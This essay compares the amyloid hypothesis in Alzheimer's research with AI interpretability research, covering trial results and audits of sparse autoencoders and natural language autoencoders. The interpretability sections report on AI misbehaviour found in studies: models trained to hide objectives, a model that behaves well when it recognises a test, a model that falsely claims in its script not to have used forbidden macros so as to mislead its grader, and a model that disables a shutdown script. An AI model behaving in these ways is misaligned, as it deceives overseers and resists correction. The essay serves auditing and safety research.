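The explanation that held up best was that earlier drugs had cleared too little plaque. John Hardy writes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s Disease* that successful treatments remove amyloid and unsuccessful ones do not. He credits this prediction to a model that Eric Karran and Bart De Strooper published in February 2022. The lecanemab result that September and the donanemab result the following year both matched it, and because the model was published first, this was a prediction in Lakatos's sense.

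Lecanemab slowed decline by 27% on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), an 18-point scale on which an interviewer rates six areas, such as memory and personal care. Donanemab slowed decline by 35% in patients with low or medium levels of tau, on a different scale that combines thinking and daily living. When the researchers included patients with high tau, the figure fell to 22%, which is some of the stronger evidence that earlier treatment works better.

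Gantenerumab is a problem for Hardy's rule because it removed about as much plaque as lecanemab did and still missed its endpoint in both trials. Defenders reply that only 27–28% of patients on gantenerumab ended with little enough plaque to count as amyloid-negative, compared with 80% on donanemab and 67% on lecanemab. Perhaps the benefit depends on how much plaque remains rather than how much a drug removes. The aducanumab trials fit this explanation, since 48% of patients on the high dose became amyloid-negative in the successful trial and 31% in the failed one.

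Santos and da Silva report that one research group estimated, across trials, that removing 10 centiloids of plaque reduces a patient's decline on the CDR-SB by about 0.06 points during a trial. The estimate assumes that the drugs affect cognition only through amyloid. Multiplying it by the amount of plaque each drug removed gives a rough prediction to compare with the actual results.

| Trial | Centiloids removed | Predicted benefit | Actual benefit |
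|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 59 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Donanemab (low or medium tau) | 88 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Aducanumab, successful trial | 64 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Aducanumab, failed trial | 54 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Gantenerumab, first trial | 66 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Gantenerumab, second trial | 56 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The group used several of these trials to make its estimate, so some agreement is to be expected. Still, five of the six results favour the drug, and the gantenerumab results look more like small, hard-to-detect benefits than evidence of no benefit.

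The same estimate implies that saving a full point in 18 months would require removing about 167 centiloids of plaque. A typical patient has only about 100, and donanemab already removes most of the plaque in most of its patients. If the estimate is right, a drug that clears more plaque can add little benefit at this stage of the disease.

### Half a point on an 18-point scale

Lecanemab's 27% slowing of decline was a small absolute difference. Over 18 months, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points and patients on lecanemab by 1.21, a difference of 0.45 points. If decline is steady, a patient on placebo takes about 13 months to worsen by 1.21 points, so lecanemab delayed decline by about five months. The same calculation gives a delay of about six months for donanemab in patients with low or medium tau.

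Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, told the Science Media Centre that the benefits are generally around 2% of the range of the tests and that nobody would notice them in an individual patient. Susan Kohlhaas of the charity Alzheimer's Research UK replied that there is no agreed definition of a meaningful benefit, and that families often tell the charity they would value a delay of several months. Howard is comparing the half-point benefit with the whole scale, from perfect health to severe dementia, while Kohlhaas is considering the same benefit against the year and a half a patient lives through.

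Researchers often use a threshold of one point on the CDR-SB. People on placebo lose 1.66 points, so a drug would have to slow decline by about 60% to meet it. The published thresholds are higher for patients who already have mild dementia, and Guth cites a 2025 analysis which found that a drug could stop the disease completely and still fall short. He uses this to argue that the approved drugs achieve little, but it seems a better argument against applying these thresholds to 18-month trials, because a test that even a complete halt would fail can't distinguish a good drug from a bad one.

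A more worrying objection is that the half-point benefit may partly reflect raised hopes. The antibodies can cause brain swelling, which appeared on the scans of 12.6% of lecanemab patients and 24% of donanemab patients. These patients or their doctors may have guessed that the patients were on the real drug, and the CDR-SB relies on interviews with patients and their families. If raised hopes improved the score of every lecanemab patient with swelling by a full point, that would add about 0.13 points to the average benefit, a substantial part of the 0.45 but not all of it.

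### Approval on the strength of a brain scan

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. Blood pressure is a good one because drugs that lower it have repeatedly prevented strokes. Plaque was a convenient surrogate for dementia because a scan can show a change within months, while memory loss takes years to measure. But researchers had good reason to trust it only if the amyloid hypothesis was right, which the trials were supposed to test.

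The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if its effect on a surrogate measure is reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm it. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both of its aducanumab trials because an early analysis predicted failure. That October it announced that, in fuller data, the high dose had slowed decline by 22% in one trial, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

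The FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether the positive trial was good enough to serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, on the grounds that it removed plaque, and three of the advisers resigned. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the required confirmatory trial before it could establish whether the drug helped patients.

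The decision gave companies a new reason to choose amyloid. An amyloid drug could now reach the market on scan results from a mid-sized trial. Lecanemab did so in January 2023 on plaque data from a phase 2 trial that had missed its clinical primary endpoint. A company with an anti-inflammatory drug had no accepted surrogate and still had to show slower decline in a large, long trial. Guth calls this regulatory path dependency, and he has a good case for the years after 2021.

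The FDA still refused donanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because too few patients had taken it for a year. Both lecanemab and donanemab later won traditional approval, for which they had to slow patients' decline as well as clear amyloid. Guth writes that both gained approval because they cleared amyloid, which leaves out the need to slow decline. For lecanemab, amyloid clearance turned out to predict a small benefit, and accelerated approval gave patients the drug about six months sooner.

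### The dispute over the Cochrane review

In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence, published a review of the antibodies. A team led by the Italian neurologist Francesco Nonino combined 17 trials, all funded by drug companies, with a total of 20,342 participants. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* summarises the team's conclusion that the effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia after 18 months is trivial. The team also concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring a meaningful benefit, and that future research should focus on other mechanisms.

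Nonino's team found that seven antibodies had an average effect of about 0.29 points on the CDR-SB, compared with 0.45 for lecanemab and 0.67 for donanemab. The result for swelling was much clearer, since it occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on an antibody and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. Most people with swelling had no symptoms, and serious side effects overall were about equally common in both groups.

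Critics objected at once to the averaging. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) counts 12 trials of drugs that missed their primary endpoints, three of aducanumab, and only two of drugs now on sale. Eight of the 17 trials tested bapineuzumab, solanezumab or crenezumab, none of which removed any plaque. Averaging them with trials of donanemab, which does remove plaque, makes the result a weaker test of whether removing plaque helps patients.

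Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws*, added that some of the trials predated the scans and fluid tests that can confirm Alzheimer's, so some of the patients may not have had the disease. The 37 signatories include Hardy, Selkoe and Aisen, who have all spent much of their careers on amyloid, but also the inflammation researcher Malú Tansey.

In October 2026, Nonino's team replied to Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026) in *Letter to the editor*. They pointed out that they had also analysed each antibody separately and that none, including the two approved drugs, reached the threshold for a meaningful effect. Averaging across the antibodies also made less difference than the critics implied. Santos and da Silva cite an analysis of lecanemab and aducanumab alone, in which the effect on the CDR-SB was only about a sixth larger than in the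 Cochrane review. That analysis left out donanemab, which has the largest effect.

The reply is weaker on whether removing amyloid helps. Nonino's team cited a 2021 analysis that found no clear link between plaque removal and cognition. As Santos and da Silva had pointed out a month earlier, the data in that analysis stop in April 2020, before the lecanemab and donanemab results, and the group behind it has since reported a small benefit. That group's estimate predicts 0.06 points for every 10 centiloids.

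So the reviewers were justified in calling the effect small, but not in concluding from their average that clearing plaque achieves nothing. This matters for judging lock-in because a small effect suggests that the target is real but not enough by itself, while no effect would suggest that the field had the wrong target. Cochrane's editors have published the exchange and stand by the review. Money may have influenced some of the critics, since Hardy has consulted for the makers of both approved drugs, but their point about plaque is correct.

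### Longer and earlier treatment

If the antibodies slow the disease, their benefit should grow with time. A drug that only eases symptoms would give patients a fixed benefit while the disease progressed as before. Researchers can distinguish these effects by offering the drug to everyone at the end of a trial. Patients who started on placebo should catch up if the drug only eases symptoms, but stay behind if it slows the disease, because their disease will have progressed further before they received it.

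In Howard's reading of the extension data for both approved drugs, people who started 18 months late had caught up after three years with those who started early. Kohlhaas reads the newer evidence as a sign of modest but lasting benefits. Neither reading is secure, because patients drop out of extension studies and those who are doing badly may be more likely to leave.

In November 2026 Eisai and Biogen presented five-year results for lecanemab at a conference in Boston. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that people who took the drug continuously had a 36% lower risk of moving to the next stage of the disease. The original trial had met its primary endpoint, but the five-year figure comes from a comparison with untreated people in other studies, not with a placebo group. People who keep up regular infusions for five years probably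 differ from the average patient in health, money and family support, and any of these could account for part of the lower risk.

Defenders of the hypothesis most want to see treatment tested before symptoms appear. The best evidence so far comes from families with inherited Alzheimer's. The original trial in these families tested gantenerumab and solanezumab and missed its primary endpoint. In 2025 researchers reported on participants who then stayed on gantenerumab in an extension of the trial. Guth calls the results the first evidence that treatment before symptoms may delay dementia. Among those who had taken the drug longest, the risk of decline was about half that of similar people outside the trial.

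That group had only 22 people, who knew they were taking the drug, and the range of plausible effects barely included zero. Still, gantenerumab had failed in people with symptoms, so a clear benefit in people without symptoms would be what the "too late" explanation predicts. Eli Lilly and Eisai have started much larger trials of donanemab and lecanemab in people who have amyloid but no symptoms. Both drugs clear plaque, so if these trials fail, defenders of the hypothesis will find it very hard to blame the timing or the drug.

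### Tau and other targets

Drugs with other targets have also failed. Guth reports that since 2022, large trials have found no benefit from the diabetes drug semaglutide or from drugs aimed at the brain's immune cells, the protein filamin A, or the supply of the protein progranulin, although these drugs engaged their targets. Of 244 Alzheimer's compounds that companies tested between 2002 and 2012, only one won approval. Because nearly all Alzheimer's drugs fail, a failed amyloid trial is weaker evidence against the amyloid hypothesis than it would be in a field where most drugs work.

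Phase 3 results for AR1001, a daily pill meant to improve blood flow in the brain, came out at the same Boston conference. The drug's effect across all 1,535 patients was not statistically significant. Its maker, AriBio, emphasised a 31% slowing of decline in patients taking no other Alzheimer's drug, and plans to discuss the data with the FDA. Eli Lilly found a similar subgroup benefit in 2012, when solanezumab appeared to help patients with mild disease, but it disappeared in the next trial.

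The most promising of the new drugs is diranersen, which Biogen designed to reduce the production of tau. In the phase 2 trial, 416 participants received injections into the fluid around the spinal cord. *Anti-Tau Agent Diranersen Slows Cognitive Decline Across Multiple Endpoints* (Meglio, 2026) reports that tau in that fluid fell by 50–65% and that scans showed less tau in every brain region examined. The trial missed its primary endpoint, a dose response in which patients on higher doses would do better on the CDR-SB. The lowest dose slowed decline by 26% after 76 weeks, and the two higher doses slowed it by 14% and 9%.

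Biogen's headline figures are for the lowest dose, which only 60 people received. The slowing averaged about 14% across everyone who took the drug, roughly half of lecanemab's. None of the doses helped on a separate measure of daily functioning.

In November Biogen reported that the low-dose group's advantage had grown to 38%, or 1.09 points, after 96 weeks. That would pass the one-point threshold that no amyloid antibody has reached. But the placebo period had ended by then. The neurologist Hanul Bhandari explains in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) that everyone knew they were being offered the drug, and that some people in the comparison group had already had a dose.

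The investigators deny that the trial failed and say it identified the best dose. They may be right, since side effects at higher doses can cancel some of the benefit. But they settled on this explanation after seeing the results, as amyloid researchers often did. Biogen plans to start a phase 3 trial in 2027. If it specifies the 60-milligram dose and the expected size of the effect in advance, the trial could prove the explanation wrong.

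## How interpretability has done when tested

Interpretability has no phase 3 trials, but since 2025 researchers have been testing its tools on practical tasks and comparing them with simpler methods. What a good or bad result means depends on the agenda's theory of impact, the chain of steps that should lead from the research to safer AI. For interpretability, the chain looks roughly like this:

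1. Researchers can split a model's internal activity into parts.
2. Those parts mean what the researchers think they mean.
3. The resulting picture is complete enough to reveal an aim that the model is hiding.
4. Developers act on what they find, for example by retraining the model or delaying its release.

All four steps have to hold, so fairly good evidence for each one could still leave the plan as a whole unlikely to work.

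Some people think this chain is stricter than necessary. Sam Marks, who works on auditing models at Anthropic, wrote in an online discussion that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He accepted that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's workings had more reason to be disappointed. If he is right, practical tests on today's models are a fair way to judge the agenda.

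### A contest with a simple probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, a version of Google's Gemma 2.

The team compared the autoencoder with a linear probe. To build a probe, researchers record the model's internal activity, x, on many harmful and harmless requests. They choose weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. A probe takes little compute and doesn't explain anything. To test the autoencoder, the team fitted the same kind of classifier to a few of its features instead of to x.

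The team expected the features to do better on unfamiliar requests, reasoning that a classifier using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful test requests came with new jailbreaks, wording that tricks a model into complying. Some harmless ones looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

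The team scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers that used a single feature mostly failed to fit even the training examples. Those that used about 20 features fitted the training examples well but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

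The team also trained a linear probe on x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. The autoencoder was losing information about harmful intent, but tests on familiar requests barely revealed the loss.

Marks objected that even a perfect decomposition of a model might not produce a better classifier. Another commenter suggested that this is because "harmful intent" is a human category and the model may represent a slightly different concept, which gives weights fitted directly to the human labels an advantage. The DeepMind team came to share some of this doubt, but one member replied that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so a large performance gap is still evidence against the tool. This seems right, although it doesn't settle whether the features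 are real.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features in an early run responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned up the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

### Promising results that disappeared

Smith and colleagues did not think their result alone justified a change of direction, but other groups were finding similar things. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared autoencoder probes with standard ones on many datasets. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simple methods did not consistently improve performance. The test was generous, because the autoencoder probes could have improved the collection without being the best method in it.

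In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, lead authors Subhash and Josh reported that their conclusions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had become more negative as the work went on. They had repeatedly been misled by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare against. They also wrote that "we really wanted SAEs to win!", so bias against the method is unlikely to explain their conclusions.

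In *AxBench* (2025), even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering, which had looked like a more natural use for features. Steering means pushing a model's internal activity in some direction to change what the model writes, as researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They got autoencoders to perform almost as well on the same tests as LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute. They used a supervised method to choose and label the features, so they already knew which concepts they wanted. Their result suggests that the autoencoders had contained useful features all along. But using supervision this way gives up one of the main attractions of autoencoders, which was finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

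After these results, DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still expected them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but doubted they would transform the field and speculated that interpretability researchers were "somewhat over invested" in them. Such overinvestment would be close to the first condition for lock-in, a share larger than the evidence supports. This judgment came from people who had helped build up the investment, but it concerned only one method, and they moved to other interpretability projects.

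### Why better scores may not mean better tools

Part of the problem was how researchers had measured progress. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so they relied on proxy measures. The most common one asks how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity while using few features at a time. Researchers often express this as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the original activity)

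A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this measure on artificial data built from known features they had chosen. In the paper's conference version, three of four leading types of autoencoder reached about 71% explained variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Artificial data may differ from a real model in important ways, but an autoencoder that fails on it gives little reason for confidence on real models, where the true features are unknown.

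For example, suppose a model represents "red" as the activity (1, 0), "car" as (0, 1), and a red car as their sum, (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for each can rebuild the red car by setting both features to 1, which gives a penalty on active features of 2λ. Now suppose it has a third feature of the same length in the direction (1, 1). This feature can rebuild the red car alone with a value of about 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the combined feature. But the "red" feature then stays inactive whenever the red thing is a car. Someone who relied on a "deception" feature with the same fault could miss a whole class of deception.

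Researchers also measure how readable the features are. An AI model reads passages that activate a feature, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature responds to other passages. Smith and colleagues warn that averaging the scores for these predictions can mislead. Suppose an autoencoder has 9,000 features that each respond to one rare pair of words and score 0.9, and 1,000 features that are active on a tenth of all words and score 0.1. The average is 0.82. Weighted by how often each feature is active, it is only 0.10, because the low-scoring features account for nearly all the activity.

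In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind concluded that it had made significant mistakes in 2024 by focusing on reconstruction. The team had found designs that reconstructed activity more accurately, but had no way to tell from a smaller error what the tool could do. Reconstruction error was a surrogate endpoint, like plaque on a brain scan, and researchers had been reducing it before anyone had shown that a lower error predicted a benefit.

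### The case for cutting back

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers) that failures like these were to be expected. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to compress the model about a billion times. If that were possible, they argued, developers could probably have built a far smaller model to begin with. The lost details would include rare and unusual cases, where many dangers lie.

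They also list earlier work that raised hopes. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in a language model that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried another set of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing one ability in a large model, and its explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

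The compression argument is a strong objection to trying to explain everything a model does, but a weaker one to narrower goals. DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly with a single list of weights, however complicated the rest of the model was. Hendrycks and Hiscott might well agree, since they recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual parts. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he has a rival method to promote. Their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" predates the most impressive uses of interpretability in audits.

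### Looking for a hidden aim

A better test for safety purposes is whether interpretability can find something that a model is hiding. In an auditing game that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025, teams investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, a team had to identify the objective behind these behaviors.

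Several human teams succeeded, as Amodei mentioned in his essay. But human teams can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore had AI agents play the game many times. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were important to winning.

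Later work by Anthropic suggests that the interpretability tools mattered less than they had seemed to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents could win the game with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on other data. The first autoencoder may have been a complicated way to search those documents. Marks had also come to think that ordinary search competed strongly with interpretability tools in the game, and he took this as evidence that fewer tasks need interpretability than he had thought.

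*AuditBench* extended this kind of test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make up to ten guesses. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and over 50% of the time with the best tools. These tools used a second AI system to produce varied prompts and collect the replies, without using any information from inside the model.

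Interpretability tools gave mixed results and helped mainly with easier targets. Sparse autoencoders usually added little, but they helped the agent detect one model's secret opposition to AI regulation, which it had never found through conversation alone. The agent saw that features such as "AI governance and oversight" were active on generic prompts, guessed that the model opposed regulation, and confirmed this with further questions.

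*AuditBench* trained its models not to confess, but did nothing to hide their behaviour from interpretability tools. One commenter pointed out that this should have favoured interpretability, and was surprised that it still didn't perform best. Another replied that the results count more against current tools than against the general idea of looking inside models. The auditing agents may also have contributed to the poor results. They often stopped using a tool after five or ten tries, and failed to recognise good evidence when they found it. A human auditor might do better with the same tools, but companies that plan to automate their audits will have the same problem.

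### Turning internal activity into words

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, are Anthropic's most promising replacement for lists of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. It uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a piece of internal activity, h, and writes a short text, z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to work out the activity. The researchers train both to make this error small:

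‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. A text that leaves out something important should make the estimate worse. The formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model.

The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

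NLAs also did well in a harder version of the auditing game, where the auditor had no access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with NLAs found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not help, because they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it. But when the auditor could search the model's early training data, it found the Oxford documents almost immediately and NLAs added nothing. NLAs are most useful when nobody can trace a problem to particular documents.

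The verbalizer's texts often contain false statements. One mentioned a white jacket that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points. However, they could check only claims about the passage, and false claims about what the model was thinking are much harder to catch.

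A later experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), gives more reason for doubt. It compared a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained normally with one that began with deliberately false summaries. The normal NLA reached 70% explained variance, and the other reached 68% even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training improved the normal NLA's reconstruction but reduced its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

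One possible reason is that both NLAs usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word alone may carry much of the information needed for reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and less training data than Anthropic's version. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible, though it reconstructed activity less well. So low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee truth for NLAs any more than it did for sparse autoencoders.

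The computation NLAs require also limits their use. An NLA generates several hundred words or word fragments for every piece of activity it reads, so it is impractical to use one to monitor a model throughout training or even to read all of a long conversation.

### Models that recognise a test

The strongest case for looking inside a model comes from safety tests that the model can recognise. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model behaved well because it had become better at noticing that it was being tested.

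Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt that suggested a test with its activity on a matching prompt that did not. They then subtracted a multiple of the difference from the model's activity as it ran, to make it less aware of the test. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This intervention on the model's internals showed that behavioural tests alone had understated the rate.

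This success did little to support the use of sparse autoencoders, which worked no better than a direction derived from one pair of prompts. The 8% figure is also uncertain, because changing a model's internal activity can have side effects. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave any worse, so the result depends on the choice of direction.

NLAs offer another way to measure whether a model recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 NLA texts indicated that the model recognised a test. They found signs of awareness in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding. The model never mentioned a test in the destructive-behaviour runs. The rate in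 ordinary conversations with users was below 1%.

Each response had fifty chances to be counted as test-aware, which could produce many false alarms. If one text in 1,000 were wrongly counted, about 5% of responses would be wrongly counted as well. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms were rarer than that. The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the tests more realistic or pushed the model's activity towards or away from awareness.

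But the verbalizer is a copy of a capable model, so it may sometimes recognise a famous test from traces in the activity when the original model had not. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model openly mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it, because the 50 random points usually missed the few sentences that mentioned it. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model thinks it is being tested.

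The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, found a more worrying example. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. The NLA texts described this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work, a motive that appeared nowhere in the model's written reasoning.

These audits give some support to every step of the theory of impact, though the least to the last step. The Russian answers led Anthropic to a fault in its training data, and it says it will continue to use NLAs in audits. Anthropic does not mention delaying or cancelling any release because of something it found inside a model.

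### Pragmatists and reverse-engineers

By late 2025, Nanda's team had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. He told Wiblin in a podcast interview that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he argued for choosing tasks on today's models that connect to a specific safety goal, and judging methods by how well they do on those tasks.

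*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first. The team had investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task. They first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internal workings. For more exploratory projects, the team allows about two weeks to find signs of progress.

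In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of fully understanding models. He compares this understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output. He also thinks a safety method is more likely to work on future models if people understand why it works on current ones. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point.

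Gao's evidence comes from small models. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team had to train new models designed to be easier to understand, and the method itself cannot scale to the most advanced models. Gao hopes the method will lead to a fully understood version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that what researchers learn from it will help with larger models.

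A strict test of an explanation would be to replace the model's real activity with activity predicted from the explanation, then check whether the model still works as well. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* describes a similar test for sparse autoencoders, and notes that the autoencoders reconstruct the activity imperfectly even before anyone adds explanations. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and have little incentive to adopt a stricter one if it won't make their results look more impressive.

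One critic replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable because it would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the explanation. Models can also compensate when researchers disable a part, making it hard to tell what that part did. The critic still wanted some people to pursue ambitious work, because it might produce new tools and remain useful if the way AI systems are built changes.

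The pragmatic programme also has critics. A reply to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory, so a demand for results within ten years might have excluded both. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that work judged against simpler methods on practical tasks will survive only if it improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a serious risk for research that takes a long time to produce results. But the same arguments would excuse disappointing results in any line of research, including one that will never work.

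### Learning or moving the goalposts?

*Interpretability Dreams*, a statement of aims by the leader of Anthropic's interpretability work (Olah, 2023), described the current task as laying foundations, above all by solving superposition. Two years later, DeepMind's team was aiming for partial understanding that helps with particular problems. A retreat like this can be a sensible response to evidence or a way to avoid admitting failure.

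The response to the sparse autoencoder results looks like learning. DeepMind's team made a prediction, tested it against a simpler alternative, published the failure and reduced its investment. Researchers were also able to change methods in about a year, so they were not badly locked in to the old one. Subhash Kantamneni, for example, helped produce the negative results on probing in 2025 and was a lead author on NLAs in 2026.

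Interpretability as a whole is harder to judge, because the pragmatic programme accepts any method that works. Its proponents acknowledge that much of it is no longer mechanistic interpretability. If people count every success with a steering direction or a simple probe as a success for interpretability, the agenda can keep its reputation while its original methods fail. Marks is stricter about probes, and counts one as a competitor to interpretability if researchers use it only to classify requests and never examine the direction it found.

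Gao avoids this problem by keeping the original goal and admitting that the score is zero, but he sets no date for it to rise. Amodei did give a date, saying Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In May 2026, the company's best new tool found a single planted motive in 12–15% of attempts when the auditor couldn't search the training data.

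## The argument from amyloid to alignment, premise by premise

Anyone who uses amyloid as a warning for AI alignment is relying on four premises:

1. Amyloid research got more money and people than the evidence warranted.
2. Institutions caused the excess, rather than the evidence.
3. Other ideas would have done better if funders had supported them earlier.
4. Alignment research is like Alzheimer's research in the ways that matter.

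Together, the first two premises mean that the amyloid field was locked in. The third is that the lock-in did harm, which needs a separate premise because a field stuck on its best available idea loses little. The fourth is that the lesson applies to alignment, which could be true of some agendas and false of others.

### Did amyloid get too much?

In *Fallacies in Neuroscience* (2022), Herrup, a neurobiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, argued that Alzheimer's researchers had turned a reasonable hypothesis into dogma through bad logic. People with the disease have plaques, but that doesn't show that plaques cause it. Amyloid is toxic to neurons, as the hypothesis requires, but a false hypothesis can also get some things right. Amyloid appears before tau, and tau before dementia, but this order alone doesn't prove that one causes the next. To illustrate the last point, Herrup added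 grey hair, which also appears early but isn't thought to cause dementia, to a well-known chart of the disease's stages.

These are good objections to weak arguments for amyloid, but Herrup's article doesn't discuss a stronger one, which comes from the family mutations. People inherit the mutation decades before their brains show damage, so the damage can't have caused the mutation. Schneider-Joseph adds that clearing amyloid with drugs also reduces tau, whereas dyeing people's hair presumably would not.

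Herrup also wrote that two basic predictions of the hypothesis had failed when researchers tested them. When they added amyloid and tau to healthy brains, Alzheimer's either did not follow or came very slowly. When they removed amyloid from patients, the patients kept declining. Schneider-Joseph reads similar evidence differently. Some people received growth hormone taken from the brains of corpses, and those whose donors had Alzheimer's developed it young. He thinks removing amyloid does little for patients because by then tau is spreading without its help. Herrup wrote seven months before the lecanemab result, which gave the second prediction some support.

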